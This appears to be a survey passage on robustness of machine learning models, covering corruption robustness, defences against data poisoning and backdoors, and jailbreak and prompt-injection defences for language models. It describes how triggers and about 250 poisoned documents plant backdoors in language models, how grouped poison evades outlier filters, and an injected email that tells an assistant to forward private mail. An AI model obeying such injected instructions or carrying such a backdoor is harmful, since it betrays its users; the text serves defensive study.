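The ImageNet gain may be somewhat smaller than 12 points. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the AugMix network for 180 passes through the data, twice the usual number. Their baseline mCE of 80.6% is also worse than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same architecture with the same clean error. Compared with that lower figure, the gain would be about eight points.

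Most of the benefit comes from the data. A WideResNet misclassified 26.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images after standard training, 17.0% after training with random chains of operations, and 13.1% when the chains were also mixed. Adding the penalty lowered this to 11.2%, but it roughly triples the training computation because the network must process three images instead of one. A developer short of compute could omit the penalty and keep almost nine-tenths of the reduction in error. Neither version adds computation at prediction time.

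### Adversarial training on corrupted images

In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images only from 29.0% to 27.2%, and raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, especially those with fog or altered contrast. The RobustBench tests found the same weakness to fog on CIFAR-10. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, because an attacker could easily create them, and fog makes every pattern faint.

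Studies probably disagree partly because they use different perturbation budgets. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images if the budget is well chosen, and that its gains add to those of AugMix. Adversarial training also did better than training on Gaussian noise, which tends to prepare a network for only one strength of noise. The 17.3% clean error in the AugMix comparison is close to the 15.9% that Hou and Liu measured for a budget of 8/255, so those networks may have been trained with too large a budget to handle corruptions well. Developers concerned mainly with corruptions have good reason to start with AugMix and then try adversarial training with a small budget.

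### Effective robustness

Software corruptions don't change a photograph's subject or composition, but photographs taken in new places differ in both. ImageNetV2 tests a milder change of this kind, using new, unaltered photographs of the same classes collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People classify the old and new photographs about equally well, but most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones.

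More accurate models tend to do better on both sets, so a higher score on ImageNetV2 does not by itself show greater robustness. Effective robustness corrects for this by fitting a line to ordinary models. Suppose three of them have these accuracies:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 57% |
| B | 75% | 63% |
| C | 80% | 69% |

The line through them is

expected shifted accuracy = 1.2 × clean accuracy − 27

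A new model with 78% clean accuracy should therefore reach 66.6% on ImageNetV2. If it reaches 69%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. In practice, researchers fit the line after converting each accuracy *a* to ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which improves the fit near 0% and 100%.

A defended model can score above the line and still be less accurate than the original model. If a defence changes model C's accuracy to 72% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, the line predicts 59.4% on ImageNetV2, so effective robustness is +3.6 points. But C was six points more accurate on ImageNetV2 without the defence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls this change from the original model relative robustness and argues that a useful defence should improve both measures.

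### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. For ordinary models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. It predicted accuracy nearly as well on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles.

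Most interventions left a model on the line that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on the standard test set. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the line, and some trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. But a network trained on 300 million of Google's images fell 0.2 points below the line.

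The type of data seems to matter more than the amount. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Effective robustness also stayed the same when they reduced the number of classes. These experiments used only ImageNet, so they cannot rule out a benefit from much larger datasets.

Robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Across models with interventions or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Robustness to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that it would help with images from a new camera or hospital.

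Some interventions did help with other natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, AugMix combined with another augmentation method scored 11.2 points above the line. An adversarially trained network with a modified architecture scored 22.7 points above it and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. In one collection of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. However, the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than without the defence, as with the altered model C above.

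### Why CLIP is more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to beat the line by a wide margin on several natural shifts. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web to match each picture with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the closest match among captions such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP does it without any training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP models lose about six points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop.

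Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on this text and another on the usual class labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, both networks had roughly the same accuracy on shifted images, so learning from language gave no extra robustness when the images were the same. Starting from OpenAI's trained text model did not improve robustness either.

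In their second experiment, Fang and colleagues used 15 million captioned Flickr images, and a CLIP model trained on these does become more robust. They trained a comparison network on the images without the text, then fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and had similar effective robustness.

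Changing the wording of the captions at prediction time did not explain CLIP's robustness. Its contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart, did not explain it either, since networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses showed little of this robustness. That left the choice of training images as the main cause. The networks in these experiments were far less accurate than OpenAI's, so language could still have an effect that appears only at a larger scale.

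Later work supports the explanation but makes CLIP's robustness less impressive. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that CLIP may do well on seemingly unfamiliar styles because its training data already contained them. If CLIP has seen many sketches, testing it on sketches reveals little about how it handles new conditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP had only a weak ability to recognize a known class in a style in which it had never seen that class, and that this ability depended on the mix of training images. CLIP's success on sketches is therefore weak evidence that it will cope with images from a rare type of scanner.

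### Data and model size across 36 models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested six kinds of change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the picture, new backgrounds, ImageNet-C corruptions and the renditions of ImageNet-R. None of these changes used knowledge of the model. The attack success rate is the share of images the model classified correctly before the change that it got wrong afterwards. For the renditions, the researchers had to estimate this rate from ordinary pictures of the same classes.

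They fitted one formula to the number of training images and another to the number of weights:

attack success rate = 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(images)

attack success rate = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(weights)

A tenfold increase in data went with about three points less attack success, and a tenfold increase in model size with about 13. These are correlations, because the models also differed in architecture and training method. Larger models usually had more data, too, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. A formula with both gives

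attack success rate = 137.7 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.5 × log₁₀(weights)

Under this formula, ten times the data at a fixed model size lowers attack success by less than half a point. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by only two points, compared with 13 under the first formula.

That probably understates the value of data. Two CLIP models in the study had the same architecture and came from the same data-collection project. The one trained on 2.5 billion images had a rate of 24.3%, against 27.1% for the one trained on 400 million, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. For another architecture, adding about 14 million images during fine-tuning lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. These are only two comparisons, but unlike the formulas, each holds the architecture fixed.

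The effect of size is also hard to interpret because Zimmerli and colleagues did not correct for clean accuracy. In the worked example above, model A loses 19% of its correct answers on ImageNetV2 and model C loses 14%, although both are exactly on the line. Larger models are usually more accurate, so part of the 13 points may come from higher clean accuracy rather than from robustness in this stricter sense.

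Curated data compared well with much larger web collections. The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models of similar size nearly matched it, but were trained on about 155 times as much data. Across the study, models trained on web collections had rates nearly seven percentage points higher than other models trained on the same number of images. Training methods also differed, so curation may not explain the whole gap.

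Selecting training images can also leave gaps in the data. One CLIP model, trained on two billion quality-filtered images, handled faint circles over a picture better than the model trained on 400 million. It did worse under the heaviest circles, with an attack success rate of 87.7%, compared with 83.0% for the other model. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

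### Averaging weights after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model such as CLIP, training it further on examples of their own task. This raises accuracy on that task but can make the model less robust. Fine-tuning CLIP's last layer on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%.

WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), averages each weight before and after fine-tuning:

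new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network no better than guessing. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network started from the original, and the networks on the straight line between their weights remain accurate. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the future shift.

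WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier fine-tuning methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet itself. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it was 3.5 points more accurate on satellite images and 6.2 points more accurate on wildlife photographs, both with geographic shifts. Across six further tests on shifted data, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 23.2 points, and accuracy on ordinary data fell by at most 0.3 points.

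The averaging adds no computation to training or prediction, because the result is a single network of the original size. This makes it one of the most efficient post-processing methods, but developers can use it only if they still have the original weights. The original model must also be able to perform the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that models trained only on images have no zero-shot classifier, so the developer must first train a final layer and use that version as the starting point.

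### Adapting normalisation layers at prediction time

Some methods keep adjusting the model while it is in use. Normalisation layers usually rescale values using the average and spread from the training images. Fog changes the average and spread of the values in new images, so later layers receive values outside their normal range.

TENT, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recalculates the averages and spreads from each batch of incoming images. It then adjusts the layers' learned scales and offsets, less than 1% of the weights, to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

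entropy = −Σ p × log(p), summed over the classes

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. TENT needs no labels because it adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, on the reasoning that confident predictions are more often right. Each adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues compared average error rates on ImageNet-C, which are ordinary percentages rather than mCE.

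| Method | Stage | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Data preparation and training | 51.7% |
| Adversarial noise training | Training | 50.2% |
| New averages and spreads only | Post-processing | 49.9% |
| TENT | Post-processing | 44.0% |

The comparison favours adaptation, because all the images in a test run had the same corruption at the same severity. If a service received one foggy picture among many clear ones, TENT would have much less data on fog to adapt to, while AugMix would be unaffected. Recalculating the averages and spreads alone can provide most of TENT's improvement. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered error from 40.8% to 17.3%, compared with 14.3% for full TENT.

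TENT computes a gradient for every image, which roughly doubles the computation per prediction. *CAMA* (2026) reports that TENT took 345 seconds to process the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, while the paper's own newer method took 409 seconds.

Rewarding confidence is risky when the predictions are mostly wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and TENT raised the error rate to 79.8%. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) found that under changing conditions, in the worst case, the model becomes confident by giving every image the same label. In a test in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), a 50-layer network with TENT classified 1.5% of foggy ImageNet pictures correctly, while EATA, another adaptation method, reached 45.6%.

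Small batches also cause problems because a few images give poor estimates of the average and spread. *DELTA* (2023) reports that this severely reduces accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) found adaptation unreliable with batches of eight and with an uneven mix of classes. Newer methods reduce the problem. The method in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reached 59.6% accuracy with one image at a time, over ten points higher than TENT.

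TENT can also make a model worse when images have changed only slightly. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse over long runs on CIFAR-10-C, but on mild changes in appearance, every method it studied did worse than the unchanged model, and TENT did worst. Developers should therefore compare adaptation with the unchanged model on lightly damaged images too, especially if most of their users' pictures are nearly clean.

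## Experiments on cleaning and filtering training data

Adversarial training, augmentation and purification all rely on training data that no one has tampered with. If an attacker has planted examples in the data, removing them before training deals with the cause, whereas repairing the model later means undoing what it learned from them.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 500 pictures of cars to CIFAR-10's training set, each with one brown pixel in the middle and the label "cat". The trained network then labelled 92% of test cars with that pixel as cats. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 92.4%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

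### Removing outliers

The usual way to clean a dataset is to discard the examples that look least like the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind on linear classifiers. They discarded examples that were:

- far from the average of their class
- far from that average along the line joining the two class averages
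- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data
- outside the main directions in which the data vary
- far from their five nearest neighbours.

The attacker aimed to raise the error on ordinary inputs, without any trigger. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, while the attacker could add only 3% to the data. Older attacks all failed against these filters. Koh and colleagues' new attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The 3% added to the spam data was about 124 messages.

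The attacks work because a filter compares each example with the others, and the attacker supplies some of the others. A strange message far from its neighbours stands out, but ten slightly varied copies are one another's neighbours. The model is also more likely to fit a tight group, so the group's loss is low and the third filter passes it. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping the poison does not weaken the attack for two common linear classifiers. Two distinct points, one per class, repeated as often as needed, can achieve any result that poison spread over many places can.

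Grouping poisoned examples together doesn't get them past the first two filters, because 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. To evade these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples within each filter's limits. One attack first chooses a bad model that still fits the training data well, then finds examples that lead training to that model. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one example can influence a model, can increase the damage, because the model is then less able to fit the poison separately from the rest of the data.

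These attackers knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The poisoned messages were only lists of word counts, and a person reading them might well have noticed that they made no sense. Outlier removal is therefore still useful against careless attackers, but a low loss or a close neighbour is poor evidence that an example has not been poisoned.

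### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures look for poison in a network's internal features instead of in the raw images. A trigger is a very reliable clue to the planted label, so training amplifies it, and the poisoned images drift away from the rest of their class. The method of Tran and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record every image's features from one of the later layers and subtract the class average.
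3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have planted, and train a new network on the rest.

The spectral signatures method targets roughly the kind of poison that fooled Koh and colleagues' fourth filter. A tight group of examples away from the average creates a strong direction of its own in the data. The fourth filter accepts examples that lie along the main directions, while the spectral signatures method removes those that are extreme along them.

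| Planted images | Backdoor success before | Planted images left after cleaning | Backdoor success after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planes labelled "bird" | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 92.3% → 92.6% |
| 500 planes labelled "bird" | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 92.3% → 92.7% |
| 250 cars labelled "cat" | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 92.5% → 92.2% |
| 500 cars labelled "cat" | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 92.4% → 92.4% |

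Even a network trained on clean data labels 1.2% of the marked planes as birds, so the method removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect even where it missed 57 of 250 planted images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, although most of the images the method discards are unpoisoned. With 250 planted images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or about 7% of the training set. It also requires training the network twice and guessing an upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

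A theorem explains when the method should work. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be the largest variance of the features in any direction, within either the clean or the poisoned images. Removing the extreme examples separates the two groups if

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

When 5% of a class is poisoned, spectral signatures can separate the poisoned images from the clean ones if the distance between their mean features is about 11σ. An attacker can try to keep this distance small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack, in which clean and poisoned images have similar features. The paper applied spectral signatures to sets of 800 images containing 100 poisoned ones, with the poisoned class already known. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but in most sets none of them was poisoned. In the best case, it found about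 half of the poisoned images.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the idea to models of program code. The attacks examined in the paper succeeded every time with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. It does not try to find the poisoned examples. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by its content alone. For images, the rule uses the sum of the pixel values. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

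Suppose 200 classifiers vote on a picture, 140 for "cat" and 60 for "dog". Adding or deleting one training example can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead of 80 by two. After 40 additions or deletions, the vote could be tied at 100 each. DPA settles ties in favour of the class listed first. If that is "cat", no 40 additions or deletions can change the answer, and if it is "dog", the guarantee covers 39. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers 20 altered examples, or 19 if ties go to "dog".

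More parts allow a larger lead, but each classifier learns from fewer examples. The last column of Levine and Feizi's results gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
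| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |

The loss of accuracy is severe on everything except handwritten digits. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists clean accuracies of 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on the same traffic signs for an 18-layer network trained on all the data. The architectures differ, but splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts evidently lowers accuracy by around 20 points, while protecting against nine changes to the 50,000 training images. Training the 50 networks takes only about 75 minutes in total, but every prediction requires running all of them.

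The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels for half of the test images. It suits a developer who trusts the source of the images but not the people who labelled them.

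According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. In that case, a vote among models trained on clean data would be right for a picture containing the trigger, and the guarantee limits how much poisoned data can change that vote.

Later work suggests that voting schemes have limited room for improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by using each example in several classifiers, which strengthens the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods, when they use the learning method that needs the fewest examples, are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its unproved conjecture is true. Further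 gains would then have to come mainly from classifiers that learn well from a few hundred examples, as the version with trusted images already does.

### Repairs during and after training

A developer who cannot clean the data can still try to keep the backdoor out of the model or remove it later. Anti-backdoor learning works during training. Networks tend to learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes, so the examples whose loss falls fastest early in training are suspect. The method sets aside a small number of these, then trains the network to unlearn the link between them and their labels. It needs no clean data, but the developer has to control the training.

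Fine-pruning is a post-processing method. It removes units that stay mostly inactive on clean images, because these units may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images. A company can apply it to a downloaded model if it has enough trusted images. *BackdoorBench* limits repair methods based on fine-tuning to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

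*BackdoorBench* includes both methods among 16 defences that it tests against 12 attacks, with between 0.1% and 10% of the training set poisoned. At 5%, most of the defences weakened the backdoor without a large drop in clean accuracy. The benchmark combines the two measures in one score:

defence score = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If a measure rises instead of falling, its fall counts as zero. If a repair lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90%, it scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2, or 0.93. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than no defence. Most defences scored well against BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a visible patch on the image. They did worse against Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and worse still on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

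An attack that poisons a moderate share of the training data may survive fine-pruning better than one that poisons a large share. As the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 rose, attack success after fine-pruning and similar repairs first increased and then fell sharply. Wu, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on plain fine-tuning. With 5% of the data poisoned, the network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so further training barely changed its weights. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more. A low attack success rate at 10%, a common setting in research, is therefore weak evidence that a repair works at 1%.

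After filtering with spectral signatures, by contrast, attack success in *BackdoorBench* mostly rose with the amount of poison. In Tran and colleagues' study, the filter missed fewer poisoned images when there were more of them. The results probably differ because the studies measure the amount of poison differently. Tran and colleagues' 10% is a share of one class, or 500 images. In *BackdoorBench*, 10% is a share of the whole training set, so 5,000 poisoned images can end up in a class with about as many clean ones, where they are no longer outliers.

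Neither anti-backdoor learning nor fine-pruning is guaranteed to work. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which new attacks quickly defeat new defences.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Developers train language models on more text than anyone can inspect, much of it from public web pages that an attacker can edit. A large volume of clean text might dilute any poisoned documents. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

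Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write nonsense after a trigger phrase while behaving normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training text per weight for half of the models, and half or double that amount for the others. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

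The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents across model sizes.

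The same pattern appeared with other attack goals and in later stages of training. Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% made little difference. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

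Diluting poisoned text with more clean data is therefore a poor defence, at least for simple backdoors. A larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant text without noticeably raising the number of documents required. Training on clean text after the poison helps more. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models on clean data alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened, though how quickly depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies of that question were inconclusive. Attackers may also need more poisoned examples to plant more complicated behaviours.

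Several of the defences above scale badly to such small shares. Tran and colleagues' formula guarantees that poisoned and clean examples can be separated if the two groups' averages are about 1,900σ apart at a poisoned share of 0.00016%, compared with 11σ at 5%. Smaller distances may also be enough, but the increase shows how quickly the task becomes harder. DPA's guarantee counts examples instead of shares, which fits the finding better. However, covering 250 added documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 language models, each trained on a small fraction of the text.

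A filter can help without catching every poisoned document, because 100 were too few for the attack to work. If the filter removes 60% of them, an attacker has to plant about 625 for 250 to get through. If it removes 99%, the attacker has to plant about 25,000. These figures assume that the attacker cannot make the documents look more ordinary, but the attackers in Koh and colleagues' study did this with their poisoned data.

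### Filtering dangerous text from pretraining data

Filtering is easier when the defender knows what the unwanted text is about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep a language model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

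The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Over 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the others to remove. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

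The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training text. This takes even less computation but removes more harmless text about biology. O'Brien and colleagues still found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Their models were fairly weak by current standards, so a stronger model could still lose a little ability.

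A model can score 46% on the public test of dangerous biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers. To measure what the filtered models no longer knew, the researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options side by side, and on this second test the filtered models did no better than chance.

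The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, the two were about equally effective. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on dangerous biology texts, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change.

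A plausible reason is that post-training hides knowledge that remains in the weights, so a little further training can bring it back, while a filtered model has to learn the material almost from scratch. The protection is limited, since one such attack took only 17 hours on two processors and an attacker with more text could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

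Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using the missing information when the prompt supplies it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, wrote 1,000 test questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they had kept their general ability to read. Models with circuit breaking did much worse, even when given the abstract, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. No model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

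The same weakness matters less for a company that keeps its model's weights private and controls which documents the model can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could offer everyone a model trained on filtered data, and connect it to a database of the biology material that was filtered out only for trusted users.

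## Language models in the laboratory and in use

Attacks on image classifiers have to stay within a perturbation budget, but a chatbot's user can type anything. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that adversarial training requires a known set of changes, and developers of language models can't list in advance everything an attacker might write. Developers therefore train against known attacks while attackers look for new ones.

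### Harmful requests and injected instructions

Attacks on language models come from users or from third parties. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer forbids, such as help with a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by hiding an instruction in an email, web page or other document that the model reads on the user's behalf. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails and finds a message with an instruction to forward the private ones to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of words and does not reliably tell which part to obey.

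Requests for dangerous content and prompt injections need different defences. A filter for dangerous chemistry will not stop a prompt injection that tells a model to forward an email, because forwarding an email is an ordinary task and the danger comes from who gave the instruction.

Clean accuracy has two counterparts for language models. One is usefulness, which researchers measure with tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The other is the rate of wrongful refusals, the share of harmless requests that the model or its filters reject. An attack success rate means little without both figures, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request.

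The success rate per attempt can also mislead, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. But one forbidden answer may be of little use to someone who needs many. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field. In its simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This estimate is too low because real attackers can retry the steps that fail, but it shows why a universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than one that works only occasionally.

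### Adversarial training on a model's activations

One way to train against unknown wordings is to attack the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, instead of its text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start with a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer to it and a refusal. Let *h* be the first part of the network, which turns the request into activations, and *g* the rest. The search looks for a change δ to the activations, of size at most ε, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

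search: minimise L( g(h(x) + δ), harmful answer ) over δ

training: minimise L( g(h(x) + δ), refusal ) over the weights

The search uses projected gradient descent, as is done with images, with a limit on the L2 norm of the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues expect it to cover more than any list of hostile prompts because activations represent text more abstractly than words do. They perturbed activations at four evenly spaced layers at once and added training on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general ability.

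The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, using plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The averages below count all six types of prompt equally.

| Version | Average attack success | Most successful attack | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
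| Refusal, embedding and latent training | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

The last version lost about 2.5 points on MMLU and refused almost no harmless requests. It also included adversarial training on embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the network's input, so its results can't be attributed to the latent step alone. Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding training separately on an older Llama model, where adding the latent step improved average robustness without increasing computation.

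Compared with ordinary refusal training, latent training needed about nine times as many passes through the network, and R2D2, an earlier method that searches for hostile text during training, needed more than 6,500 times as many. The measured attack success rates may be too high because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But the model still isn't secure, because Sheshadri and colleagues found working jailbreaks by hand.

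Circuit breaking also works on activations. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original values, while those on ordinary text and on refusals stay the same. The model then tends to become incoherent partway through a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that leaving refusals out of the text whose activations had to stay the same made the model more robust but less capable. The change in activations is easy to detect, so a developer could add a monitor that stops the answer and explains why.

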